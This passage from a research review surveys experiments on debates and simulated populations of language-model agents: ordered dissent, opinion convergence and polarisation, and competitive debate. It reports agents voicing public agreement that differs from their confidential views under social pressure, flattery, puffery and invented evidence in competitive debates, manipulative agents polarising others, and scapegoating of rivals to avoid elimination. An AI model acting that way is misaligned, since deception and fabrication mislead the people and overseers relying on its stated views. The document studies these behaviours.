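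Every agent told to disagree did so, although 52.3% of the original replies at the same points had reported strong agreement. Of the agents that received these replies, 76.0% leaned towards disagreement in return, compared with 25.7% in the original debates. But only 7.7% changed their option, compared with 6.4% originally, a difference of about four cases in 300. As before, Qwen became less attached to its own paragraph, while Inkling's attachment hardly fell.

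Research on people suggests that an opponent who has been told to disagree may have little effect. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologists Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had someone playing devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for the view they already held.

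Qian points to the agents' shared prompt and much the same knowledge, which meant that an opponent seldom raised anything the recipient hadn't already considered. The exchange about homosexuality was an exception, because Inkling raised a consideration missing from Terra's reasoning. People may discount an argument when they know the speaker is playing a part, but that can't explain Qian's result, because the recipients didn't know that their opponents had been told to disagree.

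In Qian's main debates between models from different companies, agents changed their option in about 11% of the turns that followed unforced pushback (20 of 176), compared with 7.7% after ordered opposition. This is not a fair test of sincere against ordered dissent, because agents presumably pushed back without orders mostly on questions where they really differed, and those questions also leave the most room to change. More than half of the 20 changes came from agents that reported strong agreement with their critic, so if sincere dissent has a stronger effect, it probably draws agents together.

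Nemeth's comparison was about the range of ideas that a dissenter stimulates, whereas Qian counted changes in agents' answers. An agent that keeps its answer may still have come up with more arguments. The revised paragraphs could therefore show some of the benefit that Nemeth and colleagues found in people, but nobody has counted the new ideas in them.

### Supporters and opposers over twenty turns

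Four or five turns may be too few for positions to shift. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents hold 20-turn conversations on 20 controversial topics, including the death penalty, school uniforms and free college. One agent supported the proposal and the other opposed it. The prompts told each agent that it "intrinsically" believed a given case for its side, but did not tell it to attack its partner or stand firm. Some debates paired two agents running the same model, and others paired different models. Most of the models were small, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

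Ko and Geiping turned each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that they could compare replies on different topics, such as zoos and tuition fees. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies clustered in a separate region. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's region was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own replies. These regions reflect habits of conversation. Claude Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini tended to praise their partner.

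To see what happens when two models meet, Ko and Geiping calculated how far they draw together:

contraction = 1 − (distance between their final replies when they debate each other) / (distance between their final replies when each debates a copy of itself).

If the final replies are 10 units apart in the separate debates and 7 units apart when the models meet, contraction is 30%. Contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairs. The highest was 68.0%, for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and the lowest was −1.3%, for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which is indistinguishable from zero. With a different embedding model, contraction for that last pair was −13.4%, and the margin of error just excluded zero. This is the study's only sign of two models writing less alike when they meet, and it depends on the choice of embedding model.

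Contraction can be positive even when two models move apart during a debate, because it compares their final distance with the final distance when each model debates a copy of itself. Suppose two models start 4 units apart, and end 10 units apart after debating their copies but 7 units apart after debating each other. Contraction is 30%, yet the models that debated each other ended 3 units further apart than they started. In the actual debates between copies, different models began in a shared region and moved into separate ones, so their writing grew less alike even though they never debated each other. A researcher who compared only the first and last replies of a mixed pair could mistake this separation for an effect of opposition.

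The two agents in a debate rarely moved towards each other equally. On average, Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way from its usual ending towards its partner's, while Gemini Flash moved 54%. In a debate about phones in schools, Haiku kept asking whether the two agents had really tested their consensus, and its Gemini partner soon began asking the same thing. In another debate, GPT-4o mini and Gemini stopped arguing about school uniforms and exchanged compliments until the end.

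### Assigned sides and a model's own habits

Ko and Geiping also removed the supporter and opposer roles, making both agents, again copies of one model, plain "discussants". Different models still ended in separate regions, so those regions don't depend on assigned opposition. But the control didn't pair two different models as discussants, so we can't tell whether the roles made such pairs draw together more slowly.

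Embeddings also give little information about which side an agent is on, so Ko and Geiping had each agent rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5 after every turn. Without roles, the models settled at different levels of support. Grok was fairly supportive of the proposals, while Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. With roles and mixed pairs, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they had, and some GPT opposers became supporters. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. Its replies could become more similar to its partner's in style while the two still disagreed, so neither measure can replace the other.

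Across all the conversations, agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, on a scale from −1 to 1. Direct rebuttal fell from 15.7% to 6.1% of the argument. The conversations also drifted steadily from their opening topic.

Positions softened in Ko and Geiping's study but held steady in Qian's, perhaps because Qian's agents chose their own answers before the debate, while Ko and Geiping's received theirs in the prompt. Agents may tend to return to what the model would say unprompted, which would keep Qian's agents in place and make Ko and Geiping's drift. Grok's steady support fits this explanation, since it matches what Grok did without a role. The studies also differ in the number of turns, so the explanation remains a guess. An experiment could test it by giving agents the side they had already chosen in half of the debates and the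 opposite side in the rest.

### Debate instructions and unstable roles

An earlier experiment found that telling agents to stand by their opinions could make them less consistent. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo agents national identities and put them in groups of five to discuss international relations questions from the same collection that Qian used later. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. Some groups were instructed to collaborate. Others were instructed to debate, hold firm to their beliefs and keep their identities.

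In the debates, agents introduced themselves with the wrong nationality in 3.12% of messages, compared with 0.26% in the collaborations. That is probably an undercount, because the search covered only phrases such as "As a French agent". After the debates, 15.59% of private answers matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything said in the discussion, compared with 8.85% after the collaborations.

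The instruction to debate did weaken the group's influence on its members in other ways. The agent that spoke first had less influence over the final decision, and groups were less likely to adopt the most popular starting opinion. First speakers often abandoned their own opinion before anyone else had spoken, apparently because the prompt mentioned who else was in the group, but they did this less often in debates than in collaborations.

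When an agent switches to an answer with no apparent source, the change has no clear direction, so it doesn't show that agents moved away from each other. Some of these answers may have come from the model's ordinary inconsistency. Baltaji and colleagues did not have agents answer a second time without a discussion, a control that Hao and colleagues later used to separate changes agents make on their own from peer influence. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and newer models can keep opposing roles much better, at least for a few rounds.

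### Disagreement in public and in confidence

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues studied the public-private gap in 750 conversations using ten models. In each conversation, two copies of the same model talked for five rounds and had to decide whether to promote a job candidate, submit a scientific paper or endorse a climate bill. Nobody told the agents to disagree, but their roles gave them reasons to. In the climate scenario, for example, a policy director worries that the bill can't be enforced, while the chair of the coalition wants unity before a vote.

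With only these roles as context, the two agents almost never took the same side in public. They did so in less than 2% of turns for eight of the ten models, and in at most 12% for the other two. Some conversations added context that reinforced the roles, such as a past campaign in which critics had blamed environmental groups for backing a weak law. Public agreement was still rare in these conversations, and the first agent's public and confidential answers differed only 0.5% of the time.

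The agents disagreed openly and kept disagreeing, but the experiment couldn't show them moving further apart because two agents on opposite sides of a yes-or-no question are already as far apart as they can get. In one such conversation, two Gemini 3.1 Pro agents held opposite views on the climate bill in every public and confidential answer. Only their tone varied, with more signs of anger and sadness in the confidential answers.

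Other conversations gave the first agent a reason to side with its partner. In the climate scenario, the chair would soon help decide which organisations received funding. In the promotion scenario, the candidate's sponsor had once secured the agent's promotion. Under such pressure, the gap averaged roughly 40% across models, but it was over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A small gap doesn't mean that an agent resisted the pressure. It may have given way in both versions. These are the results for four models when the pressure came from something the partner would do in the future:

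| Model | Sided with partner in public | Sided with partner in confidence | The two versions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5 | 78.7% | 25.3% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed no gap between its public and confidential answers, siding with its partner a third of the time in both. GPT-5.4 sided with its partner just as often in confidence, but did so every time in public. The public answers alone would suggest that pressure had ended the disagreement between the GPT-5.4 agents, while the confidential ones suggest that two thirds of it remained.

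In some cases agents explained the difference in the confidential version. A Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agent opposed a promotion in the first round, then publicly supported it from the second round on. In confidence, it opposed the promotion throughout, and in the last round it wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" for the sake of momentum and its sponsor's influence.

Such a remark may not be a real confession, and the earlier caution about confidential answers applies here too. A model may write about hidden doubts because people in its training text do so when they speak off the record. Confidential answers can also be less steady than public ones. In a conversation about the scientific paper, a GPT-OSS-120B agent switched sides twice in the first four rounds, both publicly and confidentially. In the fifth, it switched again in its confidential answer but not in its public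 one.

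## Do populations of language-model agents polarise?

Most simulated populations of language-model agents end in agreement. Some keep two camps that the researchers set up at the start. In the simulations where opinions moved further apart, the prompt gave agents the option of moving away from an opponent, or the researchers fixed a few agents' opinions at the extremes.

A simulated population is a computer program that stores an opinion for each agent and a network of who can read whom. Each opinion is a number, which the program puts into words for the prompt. At each step, the program picks an agent and has the model write a short message from that agent's point of view. It then shows the message to one or more neighbours, asks the model to state its current opinion in the role of each neighbour, and turns each answer back into a number.

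Suppose agents' opinions on remote work range from −1 (completely against) to 1 (completely in favour). Agent A, at 0.6, posts that commuting wastes people's lives. B reads the post and moves from 0.2 to 0.4. C also reads it, disagrees, and moves from −0.4 to −0.6. The gap between B and C has grown from 0.6 to 1.0, but only half of that growth comes from C moving away from an opponent, and the rest comes from B moving towards an ally.

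### Polarisation, extremisation and persistence

Polarisation means that opinions separate into camps, and extremisation means that they move away from the neutral middle. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, measure them as

P = (1/n) Σ (o_i − ō)² and E = (1/n) Σ |o_i|,

where o_i is agent i's opinion, ō is the average opinion and n is the number of agents. If four agents start at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, P is 0.2 and E is 0.4. If all four end at 0.8, E doubles but P falls to zero, because they hold stronger views and no longer disagree. If two end at −0.8 and two at 0.8, E is again 0.8, but P rises to 0.64.

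P is a variance, so two camps can have the same P as an even spread of opinions. Opinions of −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 give a P of 0.45, and so do two equal camps at about −0.67 and 0.67. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) therefore measured the spread of opinions separately from segregation, which is high when agents mostly deal with others on their own side. Populations with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinions but were less segregated. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) points out that hostile camps can form even in a model that contains ties but no opinions.

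As in the two-agent debates, camps that were already just as far apart at the start have persisted, not polarised.

### Populations that end in agreement

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early simulation of ten agents running GPT-3.5. Each agent had a name, an occupation, a political leaning and a starting opinion. In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reported its reaction, which a separate model scored from −2 to 2. The 15 topics all had known answers, and the agents discussed a true and a false version of each, such as that global warming is real or that it is a conspiracy.

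When agents kept a full record of their exchanges, the standard deviation of their opinions fell from 1.49 to 0.60 for false statements and 0.66 for true ones. The average opinion ended at −1.33 for false statements and 0.52 for true ones, so the agents moved towards the facts under either wording. In one run, all ten agents started convinced that global warming was a hoax and ended up rejecting the idea. Agents that repeatedly reported their opinion without talking to anybody also drifted towards the facts, so the model's own knowledge explains at least some of the convergence.

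Chuang and colleagues wrote confirmation bias into the prompt to make disagreement last. The strongest version told agents to believe only information that supported their views and to "completely dismiss" the rest. With this version, the final standard deviation of opinions was between 1.24 and 1.65, depending on the wording of the topic and the type of memory. It had started at 1.49, so the prompt mostly preserved the existing spread, although the highest figure suggests a slight widening. The instruction made agents ignore their opponents but didn't tell them to move further from their opponents' views. The pattern was similar with GPT-4, and later studies with other models also found convergence.

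In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had agents discuss a question with no factual answer, so that facts would not draw them towards one opinion. They used the ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Their populations had 140 agents, running either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, and any agent could meet any other. At each meeting, one agent argued for its opinion, and the other could accept, reject or ignore the argument. An opinion could change by one step on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

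To control for wording, the researchers ran each setup twice, once with the statement that the ship was the same and once with the statement that it was different. In almost every setup, including one that began with about half the agents at each extreme, the agents came to agree with whichever statement they were given. If they had been converging on a view about the ship, they would have agreed with one statement and disagreed with the other.

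The preprint attributes this to agreeableness and sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and go along with others. The journal version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), instead describes agents as more easily persuaded by peers who favour the statement than by peers who oppose it. This explanation fits the Mistral agents well, because they were reluctant to accept even mild disagreement with the statement. It fits the Llama agents less well, because they accepted nearly any opinion, including strong disagreement.

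*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects* (2025) distinguishes "topic bias", the pull of what a model learned about a subject, from a general bias towards agreement. Topic bias was probably the main influence in Chuang and colleagues' study, and agreement bias in the study of the ship. Both biases come from the model, so they can draw agents together even if the designer has divided them into camps.

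Convergence was also the usual outcome in Bin Tareaf's 991 simulations, most of which had 100 agents. The simulations ran mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and imitated social media, with agents able to post, reply, follow and unfollow over 30 rounds. Each agent was prompted with a personality and reported its opinions privately on a scale from −3 to 3. The results suggest that personality can keep a population divided without any instruction about enemies. The final variance in opinion was 1.34 when agents had average personalities, 0.30 when they were highly agreeable and 2.71 when they were highly neurotic. In the runs chosen as illustrations, the agreeable population ended split 98:2 on gun control and the neurotic one 51:49.

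### Camps that last

Agents can also keep disagreeing because they rarely meet anyone with a different opinion. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, tested this with 100 agents on networks with different levels of homophily, the tendency of links to join similar agents. At a homophily of 0, agents had links only to the other group, and at 1 only to their own. The agents again discussed the ship of Theseus, but this time only the statement that the ship was the same. Every agent either strongly agreed or strongly disagreed at the start. The researchers ran each setup ten times with Llama 3.2 3B and ten times with Gemma 3 4B, and tracked the share of agents holding each opinion.

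When the two groups were equal in size, most Llama agents left the extremes. At homophily levels of 0 and 0.25, "agree" and "mildly agree" became the most common opinions within 20 rounds. Higher homophily slowed the shift, and at a homophily of 1 the population ended spread across several opinions. Under the printed rules, nothing should have changed at that level, because two agents with the same opinion never update, so the network presumably still had a few links between the groups.

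The Gemma agents hardly changed their opinions at any level of homophily, and about half remained at each extreme for all 100 rounds. Isolation therefore can't explain why their camps lasted, since the camps were just as stable when every link joined agents from opposite camps. When the prompt also listed their neighbours' opinions, most Gemma agents came to agree with the statement at low homophily, but the even split remained at a homophily of 1. With the same information and a homophily of 0, Llama populations that began 70:30 against the statement ended with about 90% of agents choosing "agree". This shift towards the initial minority's view again suggests a bias towards agreeing with the statement.

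This simulation includes a form of the repelling rule from the mathematical models. The program moves an agent's opinion one step towards the other agent's if the agent accepts an argument, and one step away if the agent rejects it. The model writes only "reject", and the researchers' rule then moves the opinion away.

The original camps started at the two ends of the scale, so the rule couldn't push them further apart. A Gemma agent that rejected every argument would have stayed at its extreme, as would one that ignored every argument, so the amount of antagonism can't be measured from the opinions alone. Cau, Failla and Rossetti acknowledge that they didn't test a version without the rule.

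### Opinions that spread apart

Opinions clearly spread apart in the study of recommendations by Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues. Their main experiments used 100 agents, mostly running GPT-4.1-mini, on a synthetic network with an average of five links per agent. At each of 200 steps, one agent posted about remote work and its neighbours updated their opinions. Each agent had a current opinion and a level of stubbornness, but no memory of earlier posts.

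Without any recommendations, P ended at 0.64 and E at 0.80. The initial P was probably between 0.1 and 0.2, based on a rough calculation from how the researchers drew the starting opinions, so the population polarised considerably without recommendations. In other runs, recommendations either added links to the network or showed each post to additional readers, in both cases favouring agents with shared contacts or similar opinions. They had a smaller effect, raising P by a further 0.05 to 0.12 and E to between 0.90 and 0.92.

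Agents also read more posts when they received recommendations. When the researchers stopped each run after the same number of readings, P was between 0.68 and 0.72, so part of the increase came from more interaction. On a second kind of network, with five clearly separated communities, recommendations raised P by 0.07 to 0.14 from a baseline of 0.60.

The prompt may explain why these agents moved apart when so many others converged. It told agents that they didn't need to be polite or agreeable, and that a post they agreed with could strengthen their view, a convincing post could win them over, and a strongly opposing post could provoke "pushback", in which they moved further away. It also said that no reaction was compulsory and that keeping the same opinion was normal.

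After reading a post from the other side, GPT-4.1-mini agents became more extreme in 31% of cases, DeepSeek agents in 27% and GPT-4o-mini agents in 40%. But agents also became more extreme after reading a milder post from their own side, in 22%, 18% and 23% of cases respectively. Opposition can therefore account for only 9 to 17 percentage points. Even that comparison is rough, because the prompt encouraged both reactions.

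The chance that a GPT-4.1-mini agent changed its opinion fell from 72% at the lowest level of stubbornness to 37% at the highest. Stubbornness helps to preserve differences between agents but doesn't widen them.

A hostile tone made posts less persuasive without turning the average reader against them. Agents that all opposed remote work to some degree read a post in favour of it, written either in neutral language or with an added sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed. On average, they moved 0.23 towards the author after the neutral post and 0.06 after the hostile one. The share that moved towards the author fell from 53% to 27%.

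The starting positions also mattered. In another test, two groups of 20 agents began at −1 and 1, and polarisation fell over the next 100 steps, so opposing camps don't always repel each other. The spread in the main experiments could come mostly from allies encouraging each other, as B's move did in the remote work example, or from pushback. The researchers used the same prompt in every condition, so their results can't separate the two. Rerunning the population without the prompt's sentence on pushback would show how much of the spread depends on that sentence.

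### A few agents at the extremes

In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) studied what happens when some agents try to divide the others. They used a simpler prompt that mentioned stubbornness but didn't suggest pushback. The agents mostly ran GPT-4.1-mini, on networks taken from Reddit and Twitter and on a synthetic network. The outcome measures were again P and E.

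A small number of manipulative agents with extreme views noticeably increased both measures over ten runs, especially if those agents never changed their minds. The researchers plot these results over time but give no table of effect sizes. Part of the increase occurs because P and E include the manipulators' own opinions. Countermeasures such as showing agents neutral or more varied posts reduced polarisation, but generally not to the level seen without manipulation.

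One countermeasure used moderators that always took the side opposite to most of their neighbours, while other moderators stayed neutral. In highly polarised networks, the contrarian moderators generally reduced polarisation more than the neutral ones. In networks without manipulators, contrarian moderators could increase polarisation, because they exposed moderate agents to extreme views. The program set the moderators' positions, so this tests how opposition affects the surrounding agents, not whether a model would choose to oppose them.

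### Enemies and group identities

In none of these population studies is an agent told that another agent is its enemy. Agents in the recommendation study are told whether a post's author is a connection, but an author who is not a connection is only a stranger. The simulations therefore test isolation, stubbornness, temperament and reactions to disagreement, but hardly test antagonism between groups. A direct test would start the agents near the middle of the scale, show them the same posts, and change only whether the prompt describes the author as a friend, a stranger or an enemy.

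Some studies give agents opposing group identities. In *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization*, Malvicini, Gajewska and colleagues (2026) paired Republican agents with Democratic ones, all running Gemini Flash 2.0. The 77 pairs discussed the meaning of life and, separately, immigration policy, usually for about nine messages. Before and after each conversation, the agents rated their warmth towards both parties from 0 to 100.

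After conversations about immigration, the Democratic agents' warmth towards Republicans rose by 6.0 points on average, and the Republican agents' warmth towards Democrats rose by 1.1. The increases were almost the same after conversations about the meaning of life, at 6.4 and 1.0. These ratings measure feelings, so they don't show whether opinions on immigration changed. They suggest that opposing party labels and a contentious subject aren't enough to make agents more hostile.

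Actual hostility may lead to more hostility, but the evidence is slight. In the simulated groups of *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), a higher rate of hostile actions predicted more bias in favour of an agent's own group, but the coefficient was only 0.02. In a related analysis, the coefficients for two kinds of perceived threat were 0.28 and 0.39.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tests whether simple group boundaries alone make agents favour their own side, and *Truth or Tribe* (2026) warns that such agents may discount useful information from an out-group. Discounting what opponents say could help two existing camps persist.

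A population of agents can look polarised even when their opinions cannot change. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) fixed the opinions of 30 GPT-4o-mini agents in advance, had them discuss universal basic income on a simulated social network, and then showed the network to 122 people. In the polarised version, the agents held extreme views and argued in emotional, confrontational language. They wrote an average of 5.5 comments each, compared with 1.6 in the moderate version.

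## What does competition to win do to a discussion?

An agent can try to beat a rival without differing much from it. Suppose a city asks two agents for a plan to reduce traffic in its centre, and the first proposes free buses at weekends. If the second agent's prompt tells it to dislike the first and write differently, it leaves out buses and proposes closing the main street to cars, even if free buses would work better. If its prompt says instead that only one plan will win, it may add free buses on Friday evenings to the first agent's plan and call the result the only complete plan, which leaves the city with two nearly identical plans.

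### When copying pays

Competition can lead agents to copy each other and differentiate themselves at the same time. In *CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), two GPT-4 agents each managed a restaurant in a simulated town for 15 days, while 50 simulated customers chose where to eat. Each manager could see the other's menu, customer numbers and reviews. In one run, the first restaurant began serving local ingredients, and the second did the same two days later. The second then introduced a "Stars & Stripes Fusion Bowl", and the first responded with an "American Fusion Bowl".

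In all 15 runs, the restaurant managers both copied their competitor's menu and differentiated their own from it, but the average similarity between the menus stayed at about 36%. Zhao and colleagues did no runs without competition, so it is unclear whether competition made the menus more or less similar.

Whether an agent gains by copying another's answer depends on how the prize is divided. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models players who each submit one answer. If C players submit an answer with value d, each receives d/s(C), where s(C) grows with C. Suppose one answer is worth 5 points, another is worth 2, and players who give the same answer share its points equally. Two agents that both give the first answer receive 2.5 points each, so neither gains by switching. If a third agent joins them, each receives only 1.67, and one of them could get 2 points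 by switching to the second answer.

Raghavan proves that stronger competition of this kind makes answers more diverse, though still less diverse than would be best for the players as a group. In the example, two agents collect 5 points between them but would collect 7 if they gave different answers.

Raghavan tested the model with Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Six small language models produced the answers, and the players could adjust the temperature, a setting that makes a language model's choice of words more random. The best temperature for a player rose with the number of players. When playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. Phi-3.5 did better against many opponents because it had more valid answers to draw on. However, Raghavan calculated the best temperatures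 from sampled answers, and the language models did not read each other's answers or adjust their own to be different.

An agent can also win by making its rivals do worse. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a simulated society that eliminates the agent with the lowest contribution every ten turns. Reducing a rival's contribution then helps an agent survive as much as raising its own, so an agent can benefit from sabotaging a rival it doesn't dislike. Competition between groups may instead support cooperation within them. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites work by Tonini and Galke in which such competition helped to maintain cooperation between agents.

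### The Hunger Game Debate

In Ma and colleagues' debate, an agent wins if an evaluator adopts its proposal, and it gets no bonus for originality. In each round, the agents write their proposals at the same time, after reading everything from earlier rounds. Only the competitive version's prompt includes a single winner and a threat to remove the loser, so comparing the versions can't separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of the threat.

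The smaller group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The larger one added six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The groups had to find answers to hard search questions, develop research proposals on open questions, and write short persuasive essays on social topics.

A separate model scored every answer from 0 to 4 on each of puffery, incendiary tone, aggressiveness and sycophancy, and the average of the four is the over-competition score. Puffery is grand, unverifiable praise of one's own proposal. Incendiary tone is language meant to provoke fear, anger or urgency. Aggressiveness covers insults and dismissing a rival's ideas as incomplete or inferior. Sycophancy is excessive flattery.

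On the persuasive essays, competition raised puffery from 0.50 to 1.80, incendiary tone from 0.24 to 1.62 and aggressiveness from 0.14 to 1.17. Sycophancy fell slightly, from 0.19 to 0.13. In one debate about surveillance, an agent called its rivals' plans "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric". The hostile instructions in Qian's experiment, which carried no stakes, also changed how agents wrote to each other, but Ma and colleagues found that the quality of the work declined as well.

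These are the results for four agents. The quality column shows accuracy for the search questions and factuality for the other two tasks. To measure factuality, a program extracts the claims in an answer, searches for evidence and has a model rate each claim as false (0), partly true (0.5) or true (1).

| Task | Debate | Quality | Topic shift | Over-competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Ordinary | 0.24 | 14.7% | 0.07 |
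| | Competitive | 0.20 | 30.0% | 0.19 |
| | Competitive, fair judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Ordinary | 0.28 | 25.4% | 0.25 |
| | Competitive | 0.10 | 17.5% | 1.15 |
| | Competitive, fair judge | 0.21 | 5.4% | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
| | Competitive | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
| | Competitive, fair judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |

Competition cut the factuality of the persuasive essays nearly in half and made topic shift more than five times as common. Some of the loss of factuality may be puffery counted twice, since a puffed-up claim, such as that a new privacy tool makes any application ten times faster, would probably also fail a fact check. Accuracy on the search questions fell much less, and Ma and colleagues give no margin of error for that drop.

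The results for research proposals don't fit the account of competition as a distraction. Ma and colleagues write that topic shift was consistent across the tasks, but it fell on the proposals, even though factuality dropped from 0.28 to 0.10. Agents can evidently stay closer to their subject and still make more false claims about it. In ordinary debate, the baseline, topic shift is 14.7% on both the search questions and the persuasive essays. One of these two figures could be a copying error, since all the other figures for the search questions are whole percentages.

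With ten agents, competitive debate on the persuasive essays produced a factuality of 0.36, a topic shift of 68.0% and an over-competition score of 0.92. These figures are somewhat better than those for four agents, but the larger group also contained different models, and Ma and colleagues report no ordinary debate with ten agents for comparison. The models competed in quite different ways. In the group of four, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted the most and Claude Opus 4 was the most incendiary, while GPT-5 and ChatGPT-4o were fairly restrained in the group of ten. Newer models may well behave differently.

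### Leaving the topic without moving apart

A high topic shift doesn't mean that the agents diverged, because it compares their answers only with the question.

Suppose the embedding of the question is the vector (1, 0), and two agents begin with answers at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Both answers have a similarity of 0.8 to the question, but their similarity to each other is only 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. In later rounds, both agents drift to (0.6, 0.8). Both have moved off topic, since their similarity to the question has fallen to 0.6, but their answers are now identical, so their similarity to each other has risen to 1.

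A competitive debate could easily make the agents' essays more alike, if every agent stops writing about cultured meat and starts writing about the failings of the other proposals. The essays could also become less alike. Ma and colleagues show that competition can derail a discussion, but they didn't measure how far the agents diverged from each other. They could have done so without running new debates, by comparing the embeddings they already had of the agents' answers.

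### Fair, biased and peer judges

Ma and colleagues also tested judges that sent comments to all the agents after each round. A fair judge scored every proposal on qualities such as feasibility and novelty, and pointed out its weaknesses. On the persuasive essays, this judge reduced topic shift to below its level in an ordinary debate and recovered some of the lost factuality. The agents still boasted and attacked each other more than in an ordinary debate.

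On the search questions, the fair judge made the agents calmer but halved their accuracy, from 0.20 to 0.10. With ten agents, accuracy fell from 0.23 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge drew the agents towards one answer and discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires. Another possible explanation is that the judge may have rewarded confident mistakes, since its instructions contain no answer key and list an answer's confidence among the four qualities to score. Ma and colleagues added a fair judge only to the competitive version, so whether one would do the same harm in an ordinary debate is unclear.

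A biased judge praised one agent regardless of what it wrote. This encouraged flattery, especially from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, and puffery rose slightly for o3 and Grok 4. But aggressiveness and incendiary tone fell, even though this judge had instructions to avoid specific suggestions. Some of the fair judge's calming effect may therefore come from giving the agents a judge to address instead of each other.

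In a third version, the agents judged each other by voting for the worst proposal, and eliminated agents as the debate went on. The four behaviour scores average about 0.70 for the persuasive essays and 0.59 for the research proposals, close to the results with a fair judge. But the agents also competed through their votes. For the essays, the score for openly stating a desire to win rose from 0.05 in the first round of voting to 0.80 in the third, and the score for scapegoating, or criticising a rival to avoid elimination, rose from 0.08 to 0.42. If one agent left each round, only two remained by the third, and each could vote only against the other, which may explain part of the increase.

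### Competing for a verdict

Agents can also compete for a judge's verdict without any threat of removal. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of debate about whether a response from GPT-4 contained a mistake. In competitive debate, two debaters took opposite sides and tried to convince a judge. In consensus debate, they revised their answers towards agreement, as in Du and colleagues' procedure. In collaborative debate, they had to supply missing evidence and accept each other's correct points.

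The F2 score, which runs from 0 to 100 here, penalises missed mistakes more heavily than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone, averaged over ten runs. When it debated Llama 3.1 70B, the score was 62.1 for competitive debate, 82.1 for consensus debate and 83.5 for collaborative debate. With a weaker partner, Mistral Small, the scores were 42.9, 76.9 and 79.4 in the same order, all below GPT-4o-mini's score alone.

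Competitive debaters often invented evidence and overstated their case, while debaters seeking consensus tended to repeat each other almost word for word. Competition seems to have kept arguments different, but partly by making them less truthful. Using game theory, Chen, Niu and colleagues show that a debater whose reward depends only on the judge's verdict may have no reason to reveal the right answer. This is a worst case, and they acknowledge that competitive debate has helped judges in other studies, such as the one by Khan and colleagues.

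The comparison is somewhat biased towards collaboration. Collaborative debates took place only when the two models' first answers differed, while competitive debates covered every response, so a debater sometimes had to argue against its own answer. When Chen, Niu and colleagues limited competitive debate to real disagreements, its scores rose but stayed below those of collaborative debate. The collaborative version also checked quotations automatically and asked debaters to look for flaws in their own claims. Both features could improve the results whatever the debaters' incentives.

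### Does competition narrow the language?

In *CORE*, Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 5,760 ten-turn dialogues between eight small open models to see how incentives affect variety in wording. They told the agents to solve a puzzle together in the cooperative condition and to converse casually in the neutral one. In the competitive condition, the prompt described a negotiation in which the agents wanted to "outwit and outperform" their opponent.

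The CORE score combines three kinds of variety:

CORE = (H / log K) × (1 − r)^α × (1 − s)^β.

H is the entropy of the dialogue's themes, which is highest when the text spreads evenly over many clusters, and K is the maximum number of clusters. r is the share of phrases that occur more than once, and s is the average cosine similarity between one turn and the next. α is the exponent in Zipf's law, and a higher α means that a few common words make up more of the text. β is the exponent in Heaps' law, and a higher β means that the vocabulary grows faster with the length of the text.

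If the first factor is 0.8, half the phrases repeat, s is 0.4, α is 2 and β is 0.6, the score is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.74, or about 0.15, which is close to the average for competitive dialogues. Oddly, faster vocabulary growth lowers the score, because it raises β and 1 − s is normally below 1.

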